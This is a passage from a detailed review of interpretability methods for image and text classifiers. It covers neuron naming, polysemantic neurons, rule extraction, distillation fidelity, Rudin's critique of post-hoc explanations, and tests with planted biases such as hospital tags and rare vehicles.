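| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Pillow | 3 | 98.2% | 61.3% | 28.2% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Pillow | 3, 50 | 97.6% | 46.5% | 9.6% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 0.0% |

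A higher threshold greatly reduces false activations but also loses true ones. The article doesn't report how many, but we can estimate this for crosswalks. Half of the 47 crosswalk images had activations of 4.13 or less, and a threshold of 40% of the neuron's maximum is 4.36. At that threshold, the neuron rarely activates for other images, but it also doesn't activate for more than half of the crosswalk images.

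Dalal and colleagues call these percentages error margins and misread them. Neuron 62, named "buffet", exceeds the 20% threshold on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that when the neuron is this active, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the neuron activates on all 20. It will also activate on about 121 of the other 980, so 121 of its 141 detections, or 86%, are wrong, and most explanations that mention a buffet would be for images without one.

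The team checked the margins on 1,050 images from ADE20k, after paid workers had added missing labels. False activations were often less common on these images than on the ones from Google. For "central reservation", the share of images with any false activation fell from 85.0% on the Google images to 44.9% on ADE20k. But for "crosswalk", the share above the 40% threshold rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, so a margin measured on one collection can be far too low for another.

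### Neurons with several meanings

Some false activations come from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes one in a model that works with pictures and text. This neuron is highly active for both circles and squares, so either name would be half wrong. Its activations also spread beyond the shapes, because the model mixes information between parts of the picture. Naming by overlap is therefore less reliable in such models than in convolutional networks.

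One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Each neuron then responds to three concepts, so identifying a concept requires looking at both of its neurons. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If "bed" uses neurons 1 and 2 and "stove" uses neurons 3 and 4, a picture with both activates all four neurons, and so would two other pairs of concepts.

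Neurons may have several meanings for reasons other than superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such neurons also appear in models with capacity to spare, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact in large language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists other causes, including concepts that often appear together in the training data. This cause matters most for finding biases. If beds and bedside lamps nearly always appear together, training does little to make a network distinguish them, and a neuron named "bed" may also activate for a lamp on its own.

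It can be hard to tell a neuron with several meanings from one whose single meaning has no name. In the team's 2026 figures, neuron 43 activated on 99.4% of images of mountains and 95.5% of images of central reservations. Photographs of both often show an open view with a horizon, and the neuron may respond to that. ECII could not have found such a description because it only had lists of objects. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron might respond to colours, contrast or the position of lines instead of objects.

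Polysemantic neurons also make experiments harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that changing such a neuron affects all of its concepts. If researchers mute a neuron named "wall" and the network stops recognising bedrooms, the network may have relied on walls, or the neuron may also have detected beds. The explanatory graph can separate a filter's meanings if they occur at different positions, but not if the filter responds to circles and squares in the same place.

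Conversely, a concept can be spread over many neurons. Combining neurons can identify a concept more precisely, as the groups for pillows and skyscrapers show. Dalal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect each concept from all 64 activations together. These classifiers averaged about 92% accuracy for the concepts from concept induction, including many whose names had failed the test on single neurons. The layer therefore contains information about these concepts, but this doesn't show that the network uses it to classify scenes.

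Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, can help with both problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of these features have a clearer single meaning than neurons, and that researchers have shown that some influence a model's behaviour. Each feature still needs a name, which can be wrong for the same reasons as a neuron's name.

### From names to relations to rules

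In *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, a doctoral thesis that Mileo supervised, Ferreira dos Santos (2025) bases several further steps on such names. The thesis starts with networks trained on ImageNet, takes the names of their filters from Network Dissection, and applies the networks to CIFAR-10 and Action40, a set of photographs of 40 human activities.

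Ferreira dos Santos listed the ten most active concepts for each image. A linear classifier trained on the filters identified the ten concepts that best separated each class from the others. With a 152-layer ResNet, about 96% of images shared at least one concept with their class's list. This is a weak test, because two random lists of ten from the network's 162 named concepts would share at least one about half the time. Overlaps should be even more common here, since concepts such as "person" and "hand" appear in so many of the photographs.

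Some of the lists look biased. The concepts for "phoning" include "pool table", "bicycle" and "dog", and those for "smoking" include "airplane" and "horse". But the filter named "horse" may respond to something else in these photographs, such as brown hair or a bent arm, so the list doesn't establish that the network associates smoking with horses. Ferreira dos Santos suggests three possible reasons for the poor results on "phoning": the linear classifier, a lack of suitable concepts, or bias in the data, but the experiments do not distinguish between them.

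Ferreira dos Santos then added relations by looking up pairs of concepts in a graph of common-sense knowledge, which contains statements such as "a wheel is part of a bicycle". This gave 339 candidate relations for the classes in Action40 and 2,495 for its individual images. The test of which relations the network had learned used Visual Genome, a collection of pictures in which people have marked relations between objects. A cropped picture of a relation counted as evidence that the network had learned it if the picture activated the filters for both objects strongly enough to put them among the top ten. This confirmed 8–9% of the candidates for Action40 and 2–3% for CIFAR-10.

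This test does not show that the relations are in the network. A picture of a wheel on a bicycle contains both objects, so a network that detects each of them separately will pass. It would also pass if the wheel were lying on the ground beside the bicycle. The test can't distinguish "person riding a horse" from "person standing next to a horse" either, because both involve the same two filters. To test for a relation, one would have to move the wheel while keeping both objects visible, and check whether the network's activations or answers change in a way that depends on the arrangement.

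Matching words also causes confusion. For a photograph of people applauding, the confirmed relations included both "arm is part of a person" and "arm is part of a chair". "Arm" can mean a human limb or an armrest, and a filter with that name could respond to either or both. For a photograph of someone fixing a car, one of the two confirmed relations was "wheel is part of a bicycle".

The last step learns rules. Here GPT-4 supplied phrases for each class, 175 for CIFAR-10 and 661 for Action40, and CLIP-Dissect attached them to filters. The program FastLAS then searched for short rules that explained as many training examples as possible. One possible rule is "if body strength and gloves, then riding a bike". The table compares the rules with the linear classifier from the first step, trained on the same number of images.

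| Training images | Rules, CIFAR-10 | Linear classifier, CIFAR-10 | Rules, Action40 | Linear classifier, Action40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% | 54.9% | 1.9% | 42.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.1% | 65.9% | 3.7% | 67.1% |
| 4,000 | 20.6% | 67.5% | 9.3% | 71.8% |

The thesis counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the first five that the rules produce. Even so, the rules were not much more accurate than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on Action40. The thesis does not report fidelity, but a linear classifier trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with the same ResNet was right on 92% of test images, so the rules must have agreed with it on less than 30%. They are therefore no use as an explanation of how it classifies images.

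Ferreira dos Santos attributes the failure mainly to the names. The phrase "shaped object" appeared in almost every class of Action40, so it did not help distinguish them. For "watching TV", the extraction produced "fresh vegetables" and "clean dishes". Ferreira dos Santos treats these as noise, which is probably right, but the same phrases could have appeared if the network had learned to associate televisions with kitchens. Nobody has tested the network on pictures of televisions in other rooms.

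## How closely rules can follow the computation

Even with the right names, a set of rules may not describe how a network reaches its answers. Longer rules can usually follow the computation more closely, but beyond some length nobody can read them. How long the rules must be to follow it closely depends heavily on which part of the network they describe.

### Short rules for some layers only

Odense and d'Avila Garcez searched for M-of-N rules one layer at a time. One such rule, "at least two of A, B and not-C", is short for "A and B, or A and not-C, or B and not-C".

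The search for M-of-N rules first binarises a neuron at the threshold that is most informative about the network's final answer. It then sets a threshold for each input and negates the condition if that input has a negative weight. Finally, it ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and tries only rules that use the top few, which leaves about 325 rules to check for a neuron with 25 inputs. This shortcut can miss better rules. For the first layer of a small network that rates cars, CORELS, a more thorough search program, found rules that were 93.4% accurate, compared with 90.3% for M-of-N rules of similar complexity. But CORELS ran out of memory on a network for the DNA promoter task.

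Each rule gets two scores. Error is the share of examples on which the rule and the binarised neuron disagree. Complexity is the length of the rule when written out in full, on a logarithmic scale:

C = log(M × K) / log(Lmax)

Here K is the number of ways to choose M of the N conditions, and Lmax is the length of the longest M-of-N rule possible for that neuron. The search minimises error plus β times complexity, so a larger β gives shorter rules.

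The first-layer neuron from the Fashion-MNIST network has 25 inputs, and its longest possible rule has 67,603,900 conditions. The rule "5 of 13" expands to 1,287 combinations of five conditions, or 6,435 conditions in all, which gives a complexity of 0.49. "3 of 4" expands to 12 conditions and has a complexity of 0.14, and a single condition has a complexity of 0. The article gives errors of well under 1% for these three rules, but the figures are probably fractions misprinted as percentages, so the correct errors would be 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. It similarly gives an error of 0.013% for the last layer of a digit network, although its own table implies about 1.3%.

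The main experiments used networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. The third layer was by far the hardest to describe with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez believe that its neurons have many inputs that hardly matter individually but have a large effect together, a problem Towell and Shavlik warned about in 1993. The convolutional layers were easier, especially in a network that used the tanh function, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. The table shows these rules for three networks, first with no penalty on complexity and then with a mild one.

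| Images | Complexity, no penalty | Accuracy | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti (faces) | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

These figures overstate how closely the rules follow the network, because the method finds a separate rule for each output neuron. With ten classes, a rule that is never true would agree with its neuron about 90% of the time. If each of the ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, then at least one rule could be wrong on up to 13% of images.

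The output layer's rules are also short partly because the earlier layers have already done most of the computation. The conditions in these rules refer to neurons in the third layer, which are themselves hard to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested each rule on the network's own activations, not on the output of earlier rules, so chaining the layers' rules together would add errors that their tests didn't measure. Suppose a final rule has three conditions, and the rule for each condition is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three conditions are right only 86% of the time.

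The search found no accurate rules of any length even for the output layer of a third network trained on digits, although the article's abstract reports the opposite. In this network, the first three layers learned to reconstruct pictures without labels, and only the last layer learned to classify.

### A tree that imitates the network

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a readable model to reproduce a neural network's outputs, which they thought wiser than trying to explain its individual hidden neurons.

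At each branching point, their tree multiplies the picture by a grid of weights of the same size, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of going right:

p = σ(β(x · w + b))

Here x is the picture, w the grid, b a constant and β a setting that makes the decisions sharper. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the picture is most likely to reach. The grids along the path to that leaf are the explanation for the prediction. In a small example tree, one grid only needs to separate 3s from 8s, and it detects the two strokes that would close the open side of a 3.

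On MNIST, a convolutional network classified 99.21% of test pictures correctly. A decision tree with eight levels reached at most 94.45% when trained on the labels. It reached 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's outputs, so this method, called distillation, closed about half of the gap. Distillation helped less on a set of measurements of printed capital letters, where it raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks that supplied the outputs scored 95.9%.

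Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies of the tree and the network imply that it is between 96.0% and 97.6% on MNIST. They write that the tree works "in a completely different way" from the network, so high agreement wasn't meant to show that the two compute alike. They propose using the tree to make the decisions. Someone who inspects the tree for bias is then inspecting the model in use, which is a good reason to replace the network if the lower accuracy is acceptable. If the network stays in use, inspecting the tree may miss the network's biases.

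An algorithm that uses a network's internals can have an advantage over one that uses only its outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that distils a network into a decision tree faster than the best known methods can learn such a tree from data. But it assumes that the network's activations already represent the steps of the tree, which may not hold for an image classifier.

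### Networks with only two values

One way to avoid the losses from binarisation is to train a network whose layer outputs can each take only two values. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues did this in 2021 in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*. They also turned the images into patterns of black and white dots.

In such a network, every filter has an exact rule. A filter that covers three by three black-or-white pixels has only 512 possible input patterns, so one could list its output for each. But the list doubles with every extra pixel, and Burkhardt and colleagues settled for approximate rules with up to 40 alternatives, such as "pixel 6 is on and pixel 8 is off, or pixel 9 is on". These rules slide across the picture as the filter does, so their length depends on the size of the filter, not the picture.

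A local search finds the rules. It starts with a random formula and picks an example that the formula gets wrong. If the formula misses a patch that activates the filter, the search removes conditions from one of the alternatives. If the formula wrongly includes a patch, the search adds a condition. It repeats this many times and keeps the formula that does best on separate examples. The rules for the next layer take the output of these rules as input, so the rules together form a complete chain from the pixels to the answer, unlike Odense and d'Avila Garcez's rules.

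Burkhardt and colleagues tested the chain on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, each time separating one class from all the others. The chain agreed with the network more often than rules learned only from the network's inputs and outputs did, and its advantage was largest on CIFAR-10. This supports the case for looking inside the network. The network was still more accurate than the rules on all three collections.

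The rules are hard to read, though. A rule with few alternatives often depended on a single pixel. When a rule had too many alternatives to look at one by one, Burkhardt and colleagues added them up into one grey picture, which resembles a digit or a shoe. But the sum discards the logic, so "A and B, or C and D" produces the same picture as "A and C, or B and D". These pictures also came from a simpler network, with one convolutional layer whose filter covered the whole image.

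Burkhardt and colleagues admit that on real data the formulas are too large for people to inspect. They see a use for them in formal verification, in which a program checks whether a property holds for every possible input. Because the rules only approximate the network, a property proved for the rules might not hold for the network.

### Rules from patterns of active neurons

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) extract rules from a single layer instead of following the chain of layers. They look for neurons that separate one class from the rest, and score each possible activation threshold by its purity. Purity is the share of the class's images at or above the threshold plus the share of all other images below it. If 90 of 100 dog images and 90 of 900 other images reach the threshold, the purity is 0.9 + 0.9, or 1.8. A perfect neuron scores 2 and an irrelevant one about 1.

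Binarising the selected neurons gives every image a pattern of true and false values. Each distinct pattern among the images of a class becomes one clause, and the class's rule is true if any clause matches. For example, if there are four neurons and five dog images have the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101, the rule for "dog" has three clauses. These rules are approximate because they leave out the other neurons and the exact activations of the selected ones.

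An earlier version of the article tests the method on images. It chooses neurons by their contribution to the class but builds the clauses the same way. The last column of the table gives the range of fidelity consistent with the two accuracies, assuming both were measured on the same images.

| Network | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Average clauses per class | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
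| Four-layer network, handwritten digits | 97.64% | 89.38% | 1,636.5 | 87.0–91.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 | 47.4–95.1% |

The rules' accuracy on ImageNet is impressive, but its range is too wide to tell how well the rules describe the network. The rules are also enormous, with about 3,540 conditions for one class and 3.5 million for all 1,000 classes. Each clause sets conditions on 15 neurons.

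The rules that readers see are much shorter. Geng and colleagues give the rule "nose and ears and legs means English springer" and report that it describes 892 of 892 images. But all of these images show English springers, so the count shows that springers have noses, ears and legs, not how many pugs and Labradors would also satisfy the rule. The neurons may well respond to features particular to springers, but then the words are too general, and the rule as written is a wrong axiom.

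More worryingly, their rule for garbage trucks, "tires and truck body and truck head", may hide a bias. The rule's "truck body" seems to be neuron 1196, which detects the bodies of garbage trucks according to one passage. But according to another, it responds to the sky, trees or mountains behind a church and to the road, lawn or buildings beside a garbage truck. If so, the rule is biased towards roadside scenery, and the name "truck body" conceals it. Pasting garbage trucks onto a plain background and recording the neuron's activation would show which description is right.

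The later version of the article uses a decision tree to shorten the rules, and applies them to a transformer that sorts tweets by emotion. Rules from the first of its six layers were right on 38.9% of tweets. Rules from the last layer, with only 20 to 38 clauses per emotion, were right on 80.58%, almost the same as the transformer's own 80.59%. As with the digit networks, the end of the network was the easiest part to describe. The rules and the transformer could still disagree about individual tweets, since Geng and colleagues didn't measure fidelity there. They did measure it on four small benchmarks without images, where it was between 90% and 93%.

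### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A short list of rules cannot represent everything in a large network, but low fidelity can have other causes. Even a student with the same design as its teacher can disagree with it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20 students to copy ResNet-20 teachers on CIFAR-100. The students could have matched the teachers perfectly by learning the same weights, but they gave the same answer on only about 77% of test images.

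Stanton and colleagues tried many ways to raise the agreement between student and teacher networks. Agreement reached 86% with a teacher made of five larger networks and the best way of varying the training images. On the easier task of recognizing handwritten digits, a small network that learned to copy another with hundreds of thousands of extra images agreed with it more than 99% of the time.

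The main cause was the training process, which often failed to make students match their teachers even on the images they trained on. In one experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes and still only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way there still matched poorly, while one that started three-eighths of the way there reached nearly 100% agreement. A closely matching solution therefore existed, but ordinary training from random weights did not reach it.

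Agreement also needs a baseline, because two accurate models agree on many images even if they are unrelated. If one is right on 75% of images and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained some students to copy a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from both models being right.

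None of the studies of extracted rules covered so far uses such a baseline. ERIC's fidelity, for example, would be more informative if compared with how well rules extracted from a second network, trained separately on the same task, agree with the first network. If they agreed equally well, ERIC's fidelity would mostly reflect the task rather than anything peculiar to the first network, such as a bias.

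These results also matter for correcting a network by distillation, because a student may not adopt everything its teacher does. Ngan's student networks and those of He and colleagues learned from teachers that people had edited. In Stanton's experiments, some students were more accurate than teachers with the same architecture, which is only possible if they did not copy them fully. Higher accuracy after such a correction is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned the edit.

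### Familiar data and new data

Someone who checks a network for bias usually wants to know how it will behave elsewhere, such as in another hospital. Rules that match the network on the original images may not match it there.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, though with small transformers instead of image classifiers. In the first task, the transformers predicted the closing brackets in strings such as "([])", with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To simplify the part of the network that finds the matching opening bracket, the researchers compressed its internal lists of 32 numbers to as few as four. On strings with familiar structures, the simplified version gave the same answer as the original nearly every time. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but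 the simplified version often disagreed with it.

The compression had kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer ones. The coarse features were enough for familiar strings. Binarising a filter could have the same effect if the difference between weak and strong activations matters only in unusual pictures.

A different simplification had the opposite fault of making the network look more dependable than it was. It forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket at a time. It matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better.

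Friedman and colleagues also found a gap in a more practical task. They trained transformers to predict the next character in Java programs, and simplified one component at a time. In the worst case, when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the program, the original and simplified versions agreed on 75% of Java examples but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java programs, so new data doesn't always cause one.

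Results from Odense and d'Avila Garcez show a similar effect in an image network. They made 1,000 adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to fool a network, and their digit network got every one wrong. When they replaced its output layer with M-of-N rules, the rules got 376 right. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means that the rules disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these pictures, even though each output rule had matched its neuron on 99.6% of ordinary ones. An auditor who used the rules to predict the network's accuracy on the altered pictures would have greatly overestimated it.

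### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should not rely on explanations of this kind when much is at stake. She argues that they should build models that are readable from the start.

An explanation that matched the original model completely could replace it, so any explanation that can't must be wrong in some cases. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is among them.

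Rudin is more concerned that a surrogate can agree almost perfectly with the original model while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a surrogate may use race to reproduce scores that the original calculates from age and past crimes. Rudin does not claim to know how COMPAS works, but argues that ProPublica's model could not show it and that a bias found in a surrogate may exist only in the surrogate. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

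The logical argument is sound for a readable model meant to stand in for the whole network, but it is much weaker against a description of one part. "This network uses greyness to detect COVID-19" can be entirely true even though it isn't enough to diagnose a patient. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats Rudin's point about fidelity but concedes that an explanation sometimes shows that a network misclassified an object because it relied on a completely different part of the image.

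*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares such explanations to scientific models, which simplify the world and can still improve our understanding of it. It argues that explanations can do the same as long as users know where they depart from the model they explain. Users of extracted rules rarely know this, because most of the studies give only one figure for fidelity, which shows how often the rules and the network disagree but not on which images.

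Whether partial agreement is good enough also depends on what the explanation is for. A patient or a defendant needs the explanation of their own case to be right. An auditor can treat each rule as a hypothesis and test it on the network, as Alsallakh and colleagues did when they turned the lifeboats grey, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to run the test. Rules with 90% fidelity can therefore be very useful for finding biases. They are much less useful for showing that a network is unbiased, since the bias may lie in the 10% of cases where the rules and the network disagree.

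Rudin's alternative is also harder to apply to images. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) agrees that readable models can match black boxes on tables of data, but doubts that they can for images and sounds. It adds that systems already in use can only be explained afterwards. Rudin replies that image classifiers can be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy. Neural-backed decision trees partly support this, though only their last stage is readable.

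More recent work has not ended the dispute. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the critics' evidence before answering it, including a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained networks. Extracting rules from an untrained network is an easy way to check for this problem, and Horta's is one of the few extraction studies to include such a comparison.

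*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tries to measure what people lose by keeping the black box. It builds a predictor from the explanations alone and compares its performance with the original model's. The gap was small on the datasets it used, but according to the article, this doesn't settle the debate, which also concerns people's ability to audit and contest decisions.

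The extraction itself can easily produce false statements. While developing this test, the researchers used LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single input, and read its results from the wrong field. This reversed every explanation, so features that counted in favour of an answer appeared to count against it. The researchers noticed because the explanations predicted the model's outputs worse than a constant guess would have. To avoid repeating the mistake, they now run LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with a certain feature and check that the explanation agrees.

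## Tests in which the fault is known in advance

When rules extracted from a scene classifier include the sky, as they did before NeSyBiCor retrained the classifier, nobody knows for certain whether the classifier relied on the sky or the extraction only made it look that way. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a network on data with a known defect and confirming that the network has learned the resulting fault. They can then check whether a method finds the fault and how often it reports faults that don't exist.

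### Making a network bad at certain vehicles

In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera built networks that fail on particular small groups of images. They made some kinds of vehicle rare in training and put each rare kind in a different class from one that looks like it. For example, a network trained on few dirt bikes can mistake one for a mountain bike. That mistake produces a wrong answer if the network has to separate motorcycles from bicycles, but not if it only has to separate land vehicles from air vehicles.

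The images came from Super-CLEVR, which includes a program for drawing scenes of toy vehicles with chosen colours, sizes, materials and directions. The training set had 10,000 scenes with three to six vehicles each. Five of the 21 kinds of vehicle appeared roughly 20 times each (0.05% of all vehicles), while the others appeared about 2,800 times each. Collevati and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a convolutional network that locates and classifies objects, on these scenes with five groupings of the vehicles into classes. They then tested it on 2,500 scenes in which all kinds of vehicle were equally common.

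With the two groupings that kept the look-alikes together, the network made no errors, even though the same vehicles were rare. With the other three, which separated them, nine classes had a recall (the share of a class's vehicles that the network classifies correctly) of 95% or less. The weaknesses therefore came from rarity and separated look-alikes together, as intended.

### Rules learned from mistakes

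For each weak class, the researchers called a scene "hard" if the network had misclassified at least one vehicle of that class, and "easy" if it had classified all of them correctly. A rule learner then searched for descriptions that fit the hard scenes and not the easy ones, such as "the scene contains a dirt bike facing north". The drawing program gave the learner a list of the vehicles in each scene and their properties.

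They tried three rule learners. Popper looks for the shortest description of the data, counting both rules and exceptions. FOLD-R++ is related to the algorithm in NeSyFOLD and also learns rules with exceptions. FastLAS, which Ferreira dos Santos also used, minimises a total penalty. Here the penalty was 4 for each hard scene that no rule covered, 2 for each easy scene that a rule wrongly covered, and 10, 20 or 30 for each rule. With a penalty of 20 per rule, a rule has to cover about five hard scenes that no other rule covers to be worth including.

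Collevati and colleagues ran the learners with various settings, pooled the resulting rules, and kept conditions that appeared in at least a third of them.

| Weak class | Rare vehicle | Pooled rules that named it | Other conditions kept | Recall before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | Dirt bike | 97% | Facing north | 94% → 99% |
| Urban bicycle | Utility bike | 99% | Facing north or south | 80% → 94% |
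| Sports motorcycle | Dirt bike | 86% | Facing north | 86% → 96% |
| Specialized bus | Articulated bus | 96% | Facing north | 91% → 96% |
| Off-road car | Pickup truck | 84% | Rubber | 92% → 98% |
| High-speed vehicle | Private jet | 98% | Large, metal | 92% → 96% |
| Off-road vehicle | Pickup truck | 89% | Rubber | 95% → 97% |
| Specialized vehicle | Articulated bus | 97% | Facing north | 95% → 98% |
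| Urban vehicle | Utility bike | 96% | Facing north or south | 95% → 97% |

The pooled rules identified the right vehicle in all nine classes. But this was easier than finding an unknown bias, because the lists of properties always included the kind of vehicle. If the network had failed on blurred scenes, no rule could have described the problem, since the lists did not include blur. The researchers also simplified the rules themselves, knowing which vehicles they had made rare.

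The percentages count rules, not mistakes, and repeated runs on overlapping data can find the same rule many times. A rule can therefore be found often without explaining most of the mistakes. In the first row, dirt bikes make up a quarter of the motorcycles in the test scenes, and about an eighth of them should face north, so dirt bikes facing north are about 3% of all motorcycles. The network missed 6% of all motorcycles. Even if it missed every dirt bike facing north, the rule would explain only about half of the mistakes.

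Nobody had planted the directions or materials, so this part of the rules can't be checked against a known answer. North appeared in the rules for three different vehicles, which suggests that direction matters, perhaps because a bike or bus seen from one end shows less of its shape. Comparing recall for each direction would show whether it does.

### How the three learners differed

Collevati and colleagues repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs of 11 kinds of vehicle in five classes. Most kinds had 500 training photographs, but tandem bicycles, mopeds and station wagons had 27 each and jeeps had 53. GPT-4.1 listed the contents of the photographs, and the researchers corrected the lists by hand. In each of the four classes with a rare kind, 61% to 80% of the pooled rules named it. However, each class contained only two or three kinds of vehicle to choose from.

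In the table below, a run counts as successful if at least one of its rules agreed with a final rule for that class. The counts come from the published results for the first round of each experiment.

| Learner | Successful runs, Super-CLEVR | Successful runs, ImageNet | Rules produced, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 14 of 27 | 3 of 12 | 3 |
| FOLD-R++ | 72 of 81 | 24 of 36 | 90 |
| FastLAS | 41 of 81 | 34 of 36 | 408 |

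Popper was fast and produced few rules, but it found nothing useful for three of the nine Super-CLEVR classes and three of the four ImageNet classes. Collevati and colleagues suggest that it did worse because its rules did not include negation. FOLD-R++ was the most reliable on the drawn scenes. FastLAS did best on the photographs but was slow on the drawn scenes. There, it ran out of time on the full data for three classes and often returned no rules when the penalty per rule was high.

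The choice of learner can change the diagnosis. For off-road vehicles in ImageNet, all six of FOLD-R++'s rules involved mountain bikes, although jeeps were the rare kind. Someone using only FOLD-R++ would probably have collected the wrong photographs.

### Training on more images of the weak groups

The researchers then added images that matched the final rules and trained the networks further. For Super-CLEVR, they drew 500 new images for each rare vehicle. Recall rose in all nine weak classes, and other classes lost at most about one point. For ImageNet, they added enough photographs to bring each rare kind up to 500. Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.6%, and accuracy on the class with the tandem bicycles rose from 62.3% to 90.0%.

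These gains are probably real but somewhat overstated. The researchers measured them on the same images they had used to learn the rules and to choose how long to retrain. They did not report a comparison with adding the same number of randomly chosen images, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed. In the ImageNet experiment, they could have chosen the same extra photographs by counting the training photographs of each kind.

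A second round raised recall for urban bicycles from 94% to 98%. It failed for vans in ImageNet, whose accuracy had slipped to 85.8% after the first round. Just over half of the new rules named minivans, all of them from FastLAS, but adding 500 more photographs of minivans left accuracy at 85.5%. Collevati and colleagues conclude that balancing the data further would probably not help. But they had also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, to a hundred-thousandth of its original value. At that rate, the network could hardly have learned anything from the new photographs, so the rules about minivans may still have been right.

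### What rules about mistakes leave out

These rules describe when the network makes mistakes, not how it computes its answers. The rule "Dirt bikes facing north are hard", for example, does not show whether the network used the wheels, the outline or something else. The method needs no filter names and no surrogate, which avoids two common sources of wrong axioms, but it cannot detect when the network gets the right answer for the wrong reason. To expose a network that recognises boats by the water, for instance, the test images have to include boats on land.

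*VISLIX* (2025) also starts from groups of mistakes but describes them in sentences. It named the planted cue in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) instead looks for what the images assigned to a class have in common. This works even when the classifier makes no mistakes, but the network may not use the properties that the images share.

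### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the kind of bias that worries hospitals. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a network to classify bone age. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

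They first checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They took images that a network had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and measured the percentage that switched to the class that went with the tag. They called a network biased if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every planted signal. Most of the extraction studies lack a direct test like this.

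The team then tried three types of explanation:

- heat maps, in four versions
- TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user
- influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at tagged images. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. Neither heat maps nor TCAV worked well for the blur. With influence functions, tagged training images moved up the ranking, but a user would have to know to look for them.

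A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. The researchers found that heat maps of such images showed no clear sign of the bias, and that TCAV's scores for ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between biased and normal networks. The heat maps also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag for networks that didn't rely on it.

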